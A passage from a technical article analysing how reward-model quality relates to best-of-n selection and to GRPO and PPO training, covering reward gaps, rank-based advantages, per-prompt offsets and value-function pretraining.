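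The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all responses, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's mean from both sets of scores. Recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9 to 23.3%), and the judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random picking.

The overall correlation is higher because most of the variation lies between prompts, 74% of it for the judge and 81% for the reference. If $b_S$ and $b_O$ are these two shares, the overall correlation splits into

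$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b_S\, b_O} \;+\; r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_O)}$$

The second term is about 0.27 × 0.22 = 0.06, so roughly 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from agreement about which prompts have good responses overall. Subtracting each prompt's mean from only the judge's scores would lower the overall correlation to about 0.12 without changing any best-of-4 choice.

Landesberg also shows that if scores and true rewards follow normal distributions within each prompt and there are no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, which would make it 27% here. Ties probably account for part of the shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. When Landesberg had it compare two responses directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Some of these pairs included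 a deliberately bad response, which raises both recovery figures. In small tests with four candidates and every pair compared, however, direct comparison had lower recovery than separate scores, at 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1-mini and 69% against 80% for GPT-5.

Five judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
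| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. But it ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation reverses Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges are too few to say which correlation better predicts recovery. The results are strong evidence that overall agreement overstates how useful a judge is for best-of-n, but much weaker evidence that it leads developers to choose the wrong judge.

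Landesberg also adjusted the five judges' scores with increasing functions fitted to the reference. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Little change was expected, because increasing functions preserve the ranking that best-of-n uses.

The difference between the two correlations depends on the task. On 512 math problems with 32 responses each, only 30% of the variation in correctness was between prompts. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, a smaller difference than on the Chatbot Arena prompts. Recovery was still only about 30%.

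### Which responses have to be in the right order

The candidates in Landesberg's main experiment came from two models, one of which was given two different sets of instructions. Best-of-n normally draws all its candidates from one policy. In a pilot that did so, GPT-4.1-mini judged four responses from Llama 3.3 70B to each prompt. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot covered just 24 prompts, so the recovery estimate is imprecise, but responses from a single policy may well be harder to tell apart.

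Easy comparisons have the opposite effect. Each prompt in the main dataset also had a fifth response, which a model had written to be unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four. A policy that rarely writes such bad responses would benefit little from a judge's ability to reject them.

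Razin and colleagues found that the reward model with higher accuracy on other models' responses can even be the worse one. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs, some written by the policy they planned to train and some from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A stronger reward model judged which response in each pair was better. The table shows the two extremes.

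| Training pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| All from UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% |

Of the five reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate on that dataset's responses and the least accurate on the policy's own. A developer who chose it for its UltraFeedback accuracy would get the model that most often misorders the candidates best-of-n selects from.

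Best-of-n is also limited by how often the policy writes a given kind of response. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n makes a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the policy. If the policy produces a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 tries, best-of-16 returns that kind at most 16 times in 10,000, however highly the reward model scores it. A serious error in how the reward model ranks such answers would therefore barely affect the result of a best-of-16 test. To do well on the test, the reward model needs to correctly order the responses that the starting policy commonly writes, chiefly those near the top of the ranking.

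## GRPO depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order

Best-of-n returns the same response after any strictly increasing change to a prompt's scores. The second premise of the argument is that GRPO has the same property, and papers on GRPO often state this as fact. *COPO* (2025) attributes the direction of GRPO's update to the relative ranking of rewards within a group, and adds that GRPO encourages responses with above-average rewards and discourages the rest. *GRRM*, by Yang and colleagues, makes the same two claims. They are not equivalent, because an average depends on how far apart the rewards are and a ranking does not.

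### What standardising the rewards cancels

Suppose every reward $r_i$ for a prompt becomes $a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive. If the group's mean was $\bar r$ and its standard deviation $s$, they become $a \bar r + b$ and $a s$, so the advantage is

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a \bar r + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

which is what it was before. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe this as invariance to shift and scale. Subtracting the mean cancels the shift, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the rescaling, and $a$ and $b$ can differ from prompt to prompt.

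Each egg score is 4 plus a quarter of the amount by which the matching tides score exceeds 1. The tides scores have a different mean and four times the spread, but both prompts have GRPO advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. GRPO therefore removes the prompt offset that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. Within a prompt, it also removes the stretching that occurs when annotators make larger errors on some prompts than on others, although dividing by the standard deviation affects how much each prompt counts in training. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it removes only the offset.

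No other change cancels. If two sets of rewards $r$ and $r'$ for one group give the same advantages, then

$$r'_i = \bar r' + \frac{s'}{s}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

and this is just a shift and a positive rescaling. Squaring the scores, or stretching only the highest ones, keeps the order and changes the advantages, unless the function happens to act like a straight line on that group's scores.

### The same order with different advantages

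Suppose one reward model gives four responses rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a second gives the same rewards except that the best response gets 10.

| Response | First reward | GRPO advantage | Second reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +1.34 | 10 | +1.70 |
| B | 3 | +0.45 | 3 | −0.28 |
| C | 2 | −0.45 | 2 | −0.57 |
| D | 1 | −1.34 | 1 | −0.85 |

The order is the same, and best-of-4 returns A both times. But the mean rises from 2.5 to 4, which puts B below average, so GRPO reinforces B under the first reward model and suppresses it under the second. B's advantage becomes negative once A's reward passes 6. A very low reward at the bottom can instead lift a response above average. If A keeps its 4 and D drops from 1 to −4, C's advantage goes from −0.45 to +0.24.

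GRPO's advantages are always in the same order as the rewards. Unless all the rewards are equal, the best response has a positive advantage and the worst has a negative one. For the responses in between, the gaps between rewards determine whether GRPO trains the model toward them or away from them.

The gaps also affect how much each update changes the relative probabilities of two responses. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy in which every response in the group has its own adjustable parameter. In this policy, one update changes the log-odds between two responses by the learning rate times the difference between their advantages. For A and B that difference is 0.89 with the first reward model and 1.98 with the second, so A gains on B more than twice as fast with the second.

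Whether GRPO should suppress B depends on the true rewards. If they are 10, 3, 2 and 1, B is worse than the policy's average answer, and making it less likely is one way to raise the average. If they are 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppressing B is a mistake, and a best-of-4 test cannot detect it. Bradley-Terry training could easily lead to this mistake, because its reward gaps measure how often judges agree. For example, if B, C and D each contain an obvious typo and A does not, A may score far above three answers that are nearly as good.

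An error in the gaps can do more damage than an error in the order. Suppose eight responses have true rewards of 1 to 8. If one reward model swaps two neighbours but scores the rest correctly, its advantages have a correlation of 0.98 with the correct ones. If another ranks all eight correctly but gives the best response 20 instead of 8, the correlation is only 0.82, and the fourth-best response gets a negative advantage when it should get a small positive one. Yang and colleagues fairly point out that a wrongly ordered pair misleads the policy, but the size of that error depends on the gap between the two scores, and a perfect order doesn't rule out worse errors.

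Because the responses share a mean and a standard deviation, changing one score changes the advantages of the whole group. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, took groups of responses from a GRPO run on a nine-billion-parameter model and had the same grader score each fixed group twice. The advantages shifted together across the group, and the two sets of scores could lead to updates that pointed in partly opposite directions. How far the updates diverged depended on the policy as well as the scores, since similar shifts in the advantages had different effects at different stages of training. In best-of-n, a second scoring makes a difference only if it changes which response ranks first.

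### An increasing function can change what training aims for

The gaps between rewards affect the optimal policy as well as individual updates. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) study the KL-penalised objective that PPO and GRPO share. They prove that an order-preserving transformation of each prompt's rewards replaces the average reward in this objective with the expected highest reward among $k$ responses, which changes the optimal policy.

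The transformation changes the gaps between rewards. Its slope at a reward of $r$ is $k F(r)^{k-1}$, where $F(r)$ is the share of the optimal policy's responses that score $r$ or less. For $k = 4$, the slope is 0.5 at the median and approaches 4 at the top. Gaps between poor responses shrink almost to nothing and gaps between the best responses grow up to fourfold, so the policy gains more from occasional excellent answers than from consistently decent ones. The theorem concerns the objective, not GRPO's standardised advantages, but it shows that with a KL penalty, the end point of training depends on the gaps as well as the order. This rules out defending the premise by arguing that gaps affect only the speed of training.

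### When the order is enough

The premise that only the order of the scores matters is exactly true when a group contains only two different scores. Because a straight line passes through any two points, any increasing function changes the two scores in the same way as some shift and positive rescaling, which GRPO cancels. Such groups occur in two common settings.

One is training with rewards that take only two values, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a fraction $q$ of the group is correct, each correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each wrong one has an advantage of $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. With one correct answer in four, these are 1.73 and −0.58. Rewards of 12 and −5 would give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

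With two-valued rewards, standardising also leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for each prompt, GRPO's expected update points in the same direction as the gradient of the probability of a correct answer. The proof ignores clipping and the KL penalty, and assumes that the current policy generated the responses. Making the average correct response more likely moves the policy in the same direction as making the average wrong one less likely, so dividing by the standard deviation changes only the length of the step.

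Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, with large groups, GRPO approximately maximizes the average over prompts of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer to a prompt. Because $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ increases with $p$, the same policies maximize both on any single prompt.

The other setting is groups of two. The mean is the midpoint of the two rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the better response always has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. Vojnovic and Yun derive this result, and Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, also note that only the sign of the difference matters. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it only subtracted the mean, the advantages would be plus and minus half the gap, and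 a pair that differed by 7 would have advantages seven times as large as a pair that differed by 1.

Neither setting covers the usual case for a learned reward model, which gives almost every response a different score. Groups also usually contain more than two responses, and even in a group of three, the middle reward can be above or below the mean.

### What GRPO loses in groups of two

In groups of two, GRPO uses only the order of the rewards. It doesn't follow that the order contains everything needed to raise the average reward. Yang, Du and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible responses, each with a probability of one third, and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Each response has one parameter, its logit, which raises its probability relative to the others. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the three logits is

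$$\tfrac{1}{9}(-4,\; -1,\; 5)$$

The middle response has a negative entry because its reward of 1 is below the average of 4/3. With standardised groups of two, the expected update is instead

$$\tfrac{1}{9}(-2,\; 0,\; 2)$$

The middle response beats the worst one as often as it loses to the best one, so the pushes on it cancel. The two vectors point in different directions, so changing the learning rate would not align them.

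If the middle reward rises from 1 to 2, the average becomes 5/3, which is now below the middle reward, and the gradient of the average reward changes to $(-5, 1, 4)/9$. The standardised update does not change. Training is therefore the same under both reward functions, even though following the gradient of the average reward would make the middle response less likely under the first and more likely under the second.

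In groups larger than two, GRPO's updates also depend on the gaps between rewards. With the original rewards and groups of three, the expected push on the middle response is negative and about 7% as strong as the push on the worst one, compared with 25% in the true gradient. Vojnovic and Yun show that in groups of two without ties, GRPO favours responses that are likely to beat a response from the previous policy. They also show that as the group grows, GRPO's objective approaches the improvement in average reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a single prompt, the gradient of that objective has the same direction as the gradient of average reward. Increasing the group size therefore makes GRPO less like maximising a win rate, which depends only on the order of the rewards, and more like maximising their average, which also depends on the gaps.

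### Ties and near-ties

When every response in a group has the same reward, that reward equals the group mean and the standard deviation is zero. Vojnovic and Yun set the advantage to zero in this case, and implementations that add a small constant to the denominator get the same result. The group then contributes nothing to the update except the KL penalty, if there is one. This happens often on easy prompts with right-or-wrong rewards. A policy that is correct 90% of the time gets every answer right in 43% of groups of eight.

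A grader can also give tied scores to responses that differ in quality. Yang and colleagues found that language models scoring translations one at a time often gave the highest mark to several translations of clearly different quality, so the advantages vanished. On a set of difficult Chinese-English translations, Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 51% of pairs correctly when it scored each translation separately and 89% when it compared them side by side. (A tie counts as an error unless the reference ranking also has one.) Yang and colleagues trained their own reward model mainly for ranking accuracy but added a second training signal to keep its scores well distributed, which is a sensible precaution for GRPO because it uses the scores themselves.

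When the rewards in a group are nearly tied, GRPO magnifies the gaps between them. Rewards of 3.03, 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00 give the same advantages as 4, 3, 2 and 1. Identical scores give no training signal, but scores a hundredth apart give a full-sized one, even though their order may be mostly noise. Cui and colleagues show that if each score can be wrong by up to $\eta$, the order is safe only when the smallest gap exceeds $2\eta$. They also show that, for a given amount of noise, the error in the advantages is roughly inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation. So although GRPO cancels the scale of the rewards, a reward model whose gaps are small relative to its noise will still train the policy badly.

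### Replacing the rewards with ranks

If reward gaps are unreliable, a developer could remove them. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, do this by replacing GRPO's advantage with

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the response's rank, with 1 for the best, and $G$ is the group size. The best response always has an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. Rewards of 4, 3, 2, 1 and of 10, 3, 2, 1 both give 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so B is reinforced either way. The premise that fails for GRPO is true of GOPO. Two reward models that rank every group identically, without ties, would train exactly the same policy from the same random draws.

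Choi and colleagues argue that preference training makes reward models good at identifying the better of two responses, but that the sizes of the reward differences are noisy and poorly calibrated. Using only ranks matches the training signal to what the reward model learned and limits the influence of outliers. A GOPO advantage never exceeds 2, while in GRPO a single high score in a group of 64 can have an advantage of almost 8.

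The argument is partly right. Bradley-Terry training determines the gaps between rewards for responses to the same prompt, but not the offset shared by all of a prompt's rewards. However, the gaps are hard to learn from typical data, and they measure how consistently judges prefer one response over another rather than how important the difference is.

To test the method, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The tasks included summarising online posts and general chat, and public reward models scored the responses. GPT-5 compared responses from GOPO and GRPO policies trained for the same number of steps, choosing the response that won on most of five criteria. The table averages GOPO's published win rates over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

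| Policy | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.51 (0.47–0.57) |
| 4 billion | 0.53 (0.46–0.60) | 0.53 (0.47–0.60) |
| 8 billion | 0.57 (0.52–0.61) | 0.53 (0.46–0.59) |

GOPO wins more often than it loses in every cell, but by modest margins, and GRPO is ahead at some checkpoints. The difference in speed is larger. GOPO reached GRPO's best reward-model score on held-out prompts in roughly half the steps. At that point, GPT-5 rated it about level with the final GRPO policy, with win rates of 0.50 to 0.53.

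Some of GOPO's speed may come from the size of its advantages rather than from its use of ranks. The average squared advantage is 1 for GRPO in any group without a complete tie, and $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$ for GOPO. For groups of eight, GOPO's value is 1.71, which makes its typical advantage about 31% larger. Choi and colleagues show that larger advantages mean larger updates, and connect this with the faster growth of the KL divergence and faster convergence. GOPO's policy could therefore be ahead after the same number of steps only because it has moved further. Repeating the comparison with GOPO's advantages divided by 1.31 would help to separate the two explanations.

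Ranks can also exaggerate small differences in reward. Suppose the rewards are 10, 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00. GRPO gives the last three almost the same advantage, between −0.57 and −0.58. GOPO gives them 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so it reinforces one of three responses with nearly equal rewards and strongly suppresses another. If the differences of 0.01 are noise, so are the resulting differences in advantage. The formula also needs a rule for ties, because giving four equally rewarded responses different ranks would give them different advantages.

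### The case for keeping the gaps

Cui and colleagues do the opposite and enlarge the gaps that look informative. They train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, with access to the teacher's text but not its internal probabilities. A critic learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's, and GRPO uses its scores as rewards for groups of eight student responses.

This critic's Bradley-Terry loss compares the teacher's response with the student's, but never compares two student responses. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given teacher score and a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student responses score the same. Training therefore tends to shrink the gaps between student scores that GRPO depends on. To counter this, Cui and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each group's sorted scores towards the spacing of a normal distribution with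 a standard deviation of 1.

They then standardise the scores to $z_i$, replace each with $\mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,|z_i|^{1.5}$, and standardise again. This preserves the order but moves responses far from the mean further away relative to the others. For rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the advantages change from ±1.34 and ±0.45 to ±1.39 and ±0.27, whereas GOPO would keep them evenly spaced.

The experiments compared several ways of reshaping the critic's scores, including GOPO-style ranks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter student and GPT-5 as the teacher. Another language model graded the resulting students. On the main test set, the student scored 41.93 before training, and the teacher scored 51.21.

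| Treatment of the calibrated scores | Main test set | Average of three other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 46.69 | 46.35 |
| Only the top response singled out | 46.44 | 46.41 |
| Larger gaps for outlying scores | 47.36 | 47.13 |

Enlarging the gaps between rewards scored 0.67 and 0.78 points higher than using ranks. Leaving the calibrated scores unchanged gave 46.40 on the main test set, slightly below ranks, as Choi and colleagues would expect, and further below enlarged gaps. All three transformations preserve the critic's choice of the best response, so best-of-8 would return the same answer with any of them, apart from ties.

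This result comes from one small student, and a critic that separates a teacher from a student differs from a reward model trained on human preferences. The benefit of larger gaps also depended heavily on calibrating the critic first. Without calibration, enlarging the gaps raised the 1.5-billion-parameter student's score by 0.39 points and a 3-billion-parameter student's by 0.44. With calibration, the gains were 0.96 and 2.67. This pattern suggests that gaps help GRPO when the reward model's training has made them reliable and that discarding them is reasonable otherwise, which would reconcile the two papers.

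## PPO and the average reward level of each prompt

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so prompt offsets cancel out of its advantages. PPO subtracts the value function's prediction instead, so an offset changes its updates until the value function has learned to predict it, but doesn't change which policy is best. The third premise of the argument, that PPO needs scores that are comparable across prompts and Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee them, is therefore partly right.

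### Before and after the value function learns

Suppose a batch contains two responses to each of two prompts. The responses to prompt A have rewards of 4 and 6, and the responses to prompt B have rewards of −6 and −4. Within each prompt, the rewards differ by 2. The table gives the advantages, ignoring the KL penalty.

| Prompt | Reward | PPO, value function at 0 | The same, whitened | PPO, value function at 5 and −5 | GRPO |
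|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +4 | +0.78 | −1 | −1 |
| A | 6 | +6 | +1.18 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −6 | −6 | −1.18 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −4 | −4 | −0.78 | +1 | +1 |

If the value function predicts 0 for everything, PPO reinforces both responses to A and suppresses both responses to B, including the better one. Many implementations then whiten the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Here the mean is already 0 and the standard deviation is 5.1, so whitening shrinks the advantages without changing their signs. Whitening can't correct the problem because it subtracts the same number from every advantage in the batch, and the two prompts need different baselines.

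Once the value function predicts 5 for A and −5 for B, the advantages are plus and minus 1, as in GRPO. They match exactly because the rewards for each prompt have a standard deviation of 1. PPO, unlike GRPO, does not divide by that standard deviation. The better response to B keeps a negative advantage until the prediction for B falls below −4. Reaching that point would take 16 updates if each one closed a tenth of the remaining distance to −5.

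Cross-prompt calibration would not solve this problem. Even if the rewards in the table were perfectly calibrated, and the policy really did answer A well and B badly, PPO would make the same updates. PPO needs a value function that can predict a prompt's average reward from its text, whether that average reflects quality or an arbitrary offset. The ten-point bonus for cooking questions should be easy to learn, because the value function only has to recognise cooking questions. An offset that varied erratically between similar prompts would be much harder to learn, especially if each prompt came up only once or twice in training.

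### The proof that PPO's updates change

Wu and colleagues call a training method invariant if, for a fixed set of prompts and responses, it makes identical updates under any two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They prove that PPO is not invariant, "given the same initialization of V".

The proof is simplest for a one-token response, where the advantage is $r(x, y) - V(x)$. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward leaves the advantage unchanged only if $V(x)$ also rises by $c(x)$. Two runs that start from the same value function but use rewards with different offsets therefore begin with different advantages. The proof requires the same initial value function because, if the second run's started higher by exactly $c(x)$, it would cancel the added reward.

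Wu and colleagues' alternative, P3O, draws two responses to each prompt and bases the update on the difference between their rewards, which cancels any offset. They compared it with PPO on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions from a public dialogue dataset, using policies with one and six billion parameters. P3O reached higher rewards for a given KL divergence, and on the dialogue questions GPT-4 preferred its responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time. Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate by tuning PPO and gave both methods the same number of responses, so the setup did not obviously favour P3O.

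This 2023 result is weak evidence about the effect of offsets in particular, because P3O also drops the value function and updates whole responses instead of single tokens. Either change could explain its advantage. A direct test would add known random offsets to one reward model's scores and run PPO with and without them.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The theorem is about the update from one particular batch. Averaged over the responses that the policy might produce, the effect of an offset on the basic policy gradient is zero. For any number $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt,

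$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b(x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Wu and colleagues use this identity to derive P3O, so it doesn't conflict with their theorem. An offset changes individual updates, and those changes cancel on average.

Suppose the policy gives each of prompt A's two responses a probability of one half, controls each with its own logit, and draws one response per update. With a value function at 0, drawing the response with reward 6 raises the better response's logit by 3 times the learning rate, and drawing the one with reward 4 lowers it by 2 times the learning rate, for an average increase of 0.5 times the learning rate. With a value function at 5, either draw raises the logit by exactly that amount. The unlearned offset therefore cancels on average,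 but it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 times the learning rate, five times the average increase. PPO would need to average about 25 responses to reduce the noise to the size of that increase.

The objective itself hardly notices the offset. Adding $c(x)$ to every reward raises the average reward by the average of $c(x)$ over the training prompts. That amount is the same for every policy, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts, so the best policy remains the best. For the KL-penalised objective there is also an explicit formula. If the policy could take any form at all, the optimum would be

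$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An offset multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, so it cancels. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, rely on this when they predict the outcome of training on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. They subtract each prompt's mean reward before working out how to combine the policies, which throws the offsets away.

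Offsets therefore affect PPO's training path, noise and stability, but not its ideal solution. The size of the effect depends on how quickly and accurately the value function learns the offsets.

### Where the cancellation is incomplete

Common features of PPO can turn some of this noise into a consistent bias. One is generalized advantage estimation, which weights a prediction error $k$ steps ahead by $\lambda^k$. Suppose the value function misses the same reward offset $c$ at every token of a $T$-token response. Only the last prediction error contains $c$, because the reward arrives there, so the advantage of token $t$ changes by $\lambda^{T-t} c$.

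With $\lambda = 1$, every token's advantage changes by $c$, and the changes cancel on average as before. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the change is $0.60c$ for a token ten places from the end and $0.006c$ for one 100 places from the end, so it depends on how soon the response ends, which the policy can influence. If $c$ is 10, ending the response now instead of ten tokens later raises the current token's advantage by about 4 points. Until the value function learns the offset, a positive offset therefore pushes the policy towards shorter responses and a negative one towards longer responses.

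The clipping limit for a token depends on the sign of its advantage, so an offset that changes the sign also changes the limit. The identity above holds exactly for the first step on a fresh batch, but not for later steps in which some tokens have reached a limit.

Reward normalisation can change the optimum. Some implementations divide rewards by a running standard deviation, which includes the variation between prompts. In the example, the standard deviation is 5.1 with the offsets and 1 without them. If PPO divides the reward model's scores by this number before it subtracts the KL penalty, the offsets make the gap between two responses to the same prompt about five times smaller relative to the penalty. This has the same effect as making $\beta$ about five times larger, so the policy stays closer to its starting point. Limiting rewards to a fixed range can also shrink the gap. With limits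 of −5 and 5, the rewards for prompt A become 4 and 5, and half of the gap is lost.

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation significantly slowed learning. The standard deviation kept growing during training, so the rewards that reached the policy kept shrinking. They got better results without this step.

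### How well value functions learn

The value function's starting point determines how much it has to learn. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often start it from the initial policy or, if there is one, from the reward model, with a new output layer that produces a single number. A value function that starts as a copy of the policy with a random output layer has to learn the reward model's offsets from scratch.

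Those offsets can be large. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model whose scores on a standard benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. A response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Part of this range reflects real differences between responses, but a value function that started at 0 would give nearly all the responses a negative advantage.

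Starting from the reward model seems to avoid this at the end of a response, where a copy of it already predicts the full score, including the offset. The copy is much less reliable earlier on, because reward models learn to score finished responses. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), a study of training on long chains of reasoning, reports that the copied model's predictions started low and rose over the response, which made the advantages of early tokens too high. Policies trained this way drifted towards short responses and stopped reasoning at length.

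That paper's remedy is value pretraining, in which the value function trains on responses from a fixed policy until its value predictions are good, and only then does PPO start. *VAPO* (2025) also uses value pretraining and reports that PPO without it led to collapsed response lengths and worse performance on long reasoning tasks. It also trains the value function with $\lambda = 1$, so that the targets are the actual returns, and recommends this even when the policy's advantages use a smaller $\lambda$.

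Researchers usually measure a value function's accuracy by its explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

where $G$ is the return and $V$ the prediction. A perfect value function scores 1, one that always predicts the same number scores 0, and one that does worse than a constant scores below 0.

*T1* (2026), a report on training agents to work in a computer terminal, shows how poorly a value function can predict returns at the start of training. Without pretraining, its explained variance began at −33.6, which means the variance of its errors was almost 35 times that of the returns. Explained variance was negative for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. In a run that pretrained the value function for one pass through a set of tasks, it was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different training tasks, so pretraining may not explain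 the whole difference.

*EVPO* (2026) tests whether a poor value function harms the policy in two puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake. One experiment replaced the value function's predictions with the average return of the batch for the first 50 or 25 steps. Another trained the value function alone for 200 steps before the policy started to learn. Both changes improved on ordinary PPO. The batch average leaves every prompt's offset in place, so the first result means that an untrained value function can be worse than predicting a single number for everything.

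The harm can also reach the policy more directly when the policy and value function share a network. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to use tools, the value function is a small addition to the policy's network. The paper calls pretraining the value function essential because its early, random updates otherwise damage the shared layers. Rewards in that paper lie between 0 and 1, so with a reward model that scores around −15, the early errors and the resulting updates could be many times larger.

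Pretraining the value function on more varied data seems to help at first. *S3AC* (2026) compares a value function pretrained on responses from policies of different strengths with one pretrained only on the initial policy's responses. The first had higher explained variance early in training, but the difference shrank as the second adapted. The two were also pretrained on different amounts of data, so variety may not be the only cause.

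*Le Critique* (2026) used only 20 steps of value pretraining, but its value functions could still outperform a group-mean baseline like GRPO's when they received useful information that the policy did not have. The paper suggests reusing a pretrained value function across many training runs to save computation. That would be risky when comparing reward models, because each has its own offsets. A value function pretrained on one reward model would start with the wrong predictions for the next, and PPO might then favour reward models whose offsets were similar to those of the one used for pretraining. For a fair comparison, each reward model needs its own value pretraining.

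### What explained variance can hide

The offsets can be harmful even when the explained variance is high. In the example with prompts A and B, the variance of the rewards is 26, and only 1 of that lies within prompts. A value function with an explained variance of 0.8 leaves an error variance of 5.2. At least 4.2 of this comes from errors in the value function's predictions for the two prompts, which is more than four times the variance from differences between responses.

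Explained variance can also be high when the value function predicts only each prompt's average reward. Predicting the averages, 5 and −5, at every token gives an explained variance of 0.96. These predictions remove the offsets, but they don't help identify which part of a response made it good or bad, which is the main reason for predicting at every token.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that value functions are poor at this second task. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value function barely beat chance at picking the more promising next step in a solution, and its predictions were also biased.

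Their method, VinePPO, replaces the value function with direct sampling. At each step of a solution, it samples several new continuations from the policy and uses their average reward as the prediction. VinePPO outperformed ordinary PPO on both mathematics datasets they used, and it reached the baselines' best performance in as little as a third of the time, even though each update usually took longer. They had tuned PPO extensively and gave VinePPO the same settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

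These experiments had no reward model, so there were no arbitrary offsets, although some problems were easier than others. They show that a carefully tuned value function can be inaccurate within responses, but they are weaker evidence about its accuracy across prompts. With a learned reward model, VinePPO's predictions would include any offset, because the continuations answer the same prompt as the original response. The offset would cancel exactly, even with one continuation per step.

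### Removing offsets before PPO

A developer can remove the offsets from the rewards so that the value function doesn't have to learn them. To do this, Shen and colleagues generate a few responses to every training prompt with the initial policy, score them, and subtract the average score from all later rewards for that prompt. PPO then trains on the difference, which they call the contrastive reward.

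The average reward of a few responses is an imprecise estimate of the prompt's true average. With one baseline response to prompt A, the method subtracts either 4 or 6, when the true average is 5. Because the subtracted number stays fixed throughout training, the error acts as a new offset of plus or minus 1. This is much smaller than the original offset of 5, and it shrinks as the number of baseline responses grows.

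Shen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue, summaries and safety prompts, and compared the results with ordinary PPO. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which UltraRM, a separate reward model, scored the contrastive version's response higher.

| Baseline responses per prompt | Dialogue | Summaries | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2 | 74.0 | 51.4 |
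| 3 | 52.4 | 81.0 | 51.4 |
| 5 | 54.4 | 80.0 | 51.8 |

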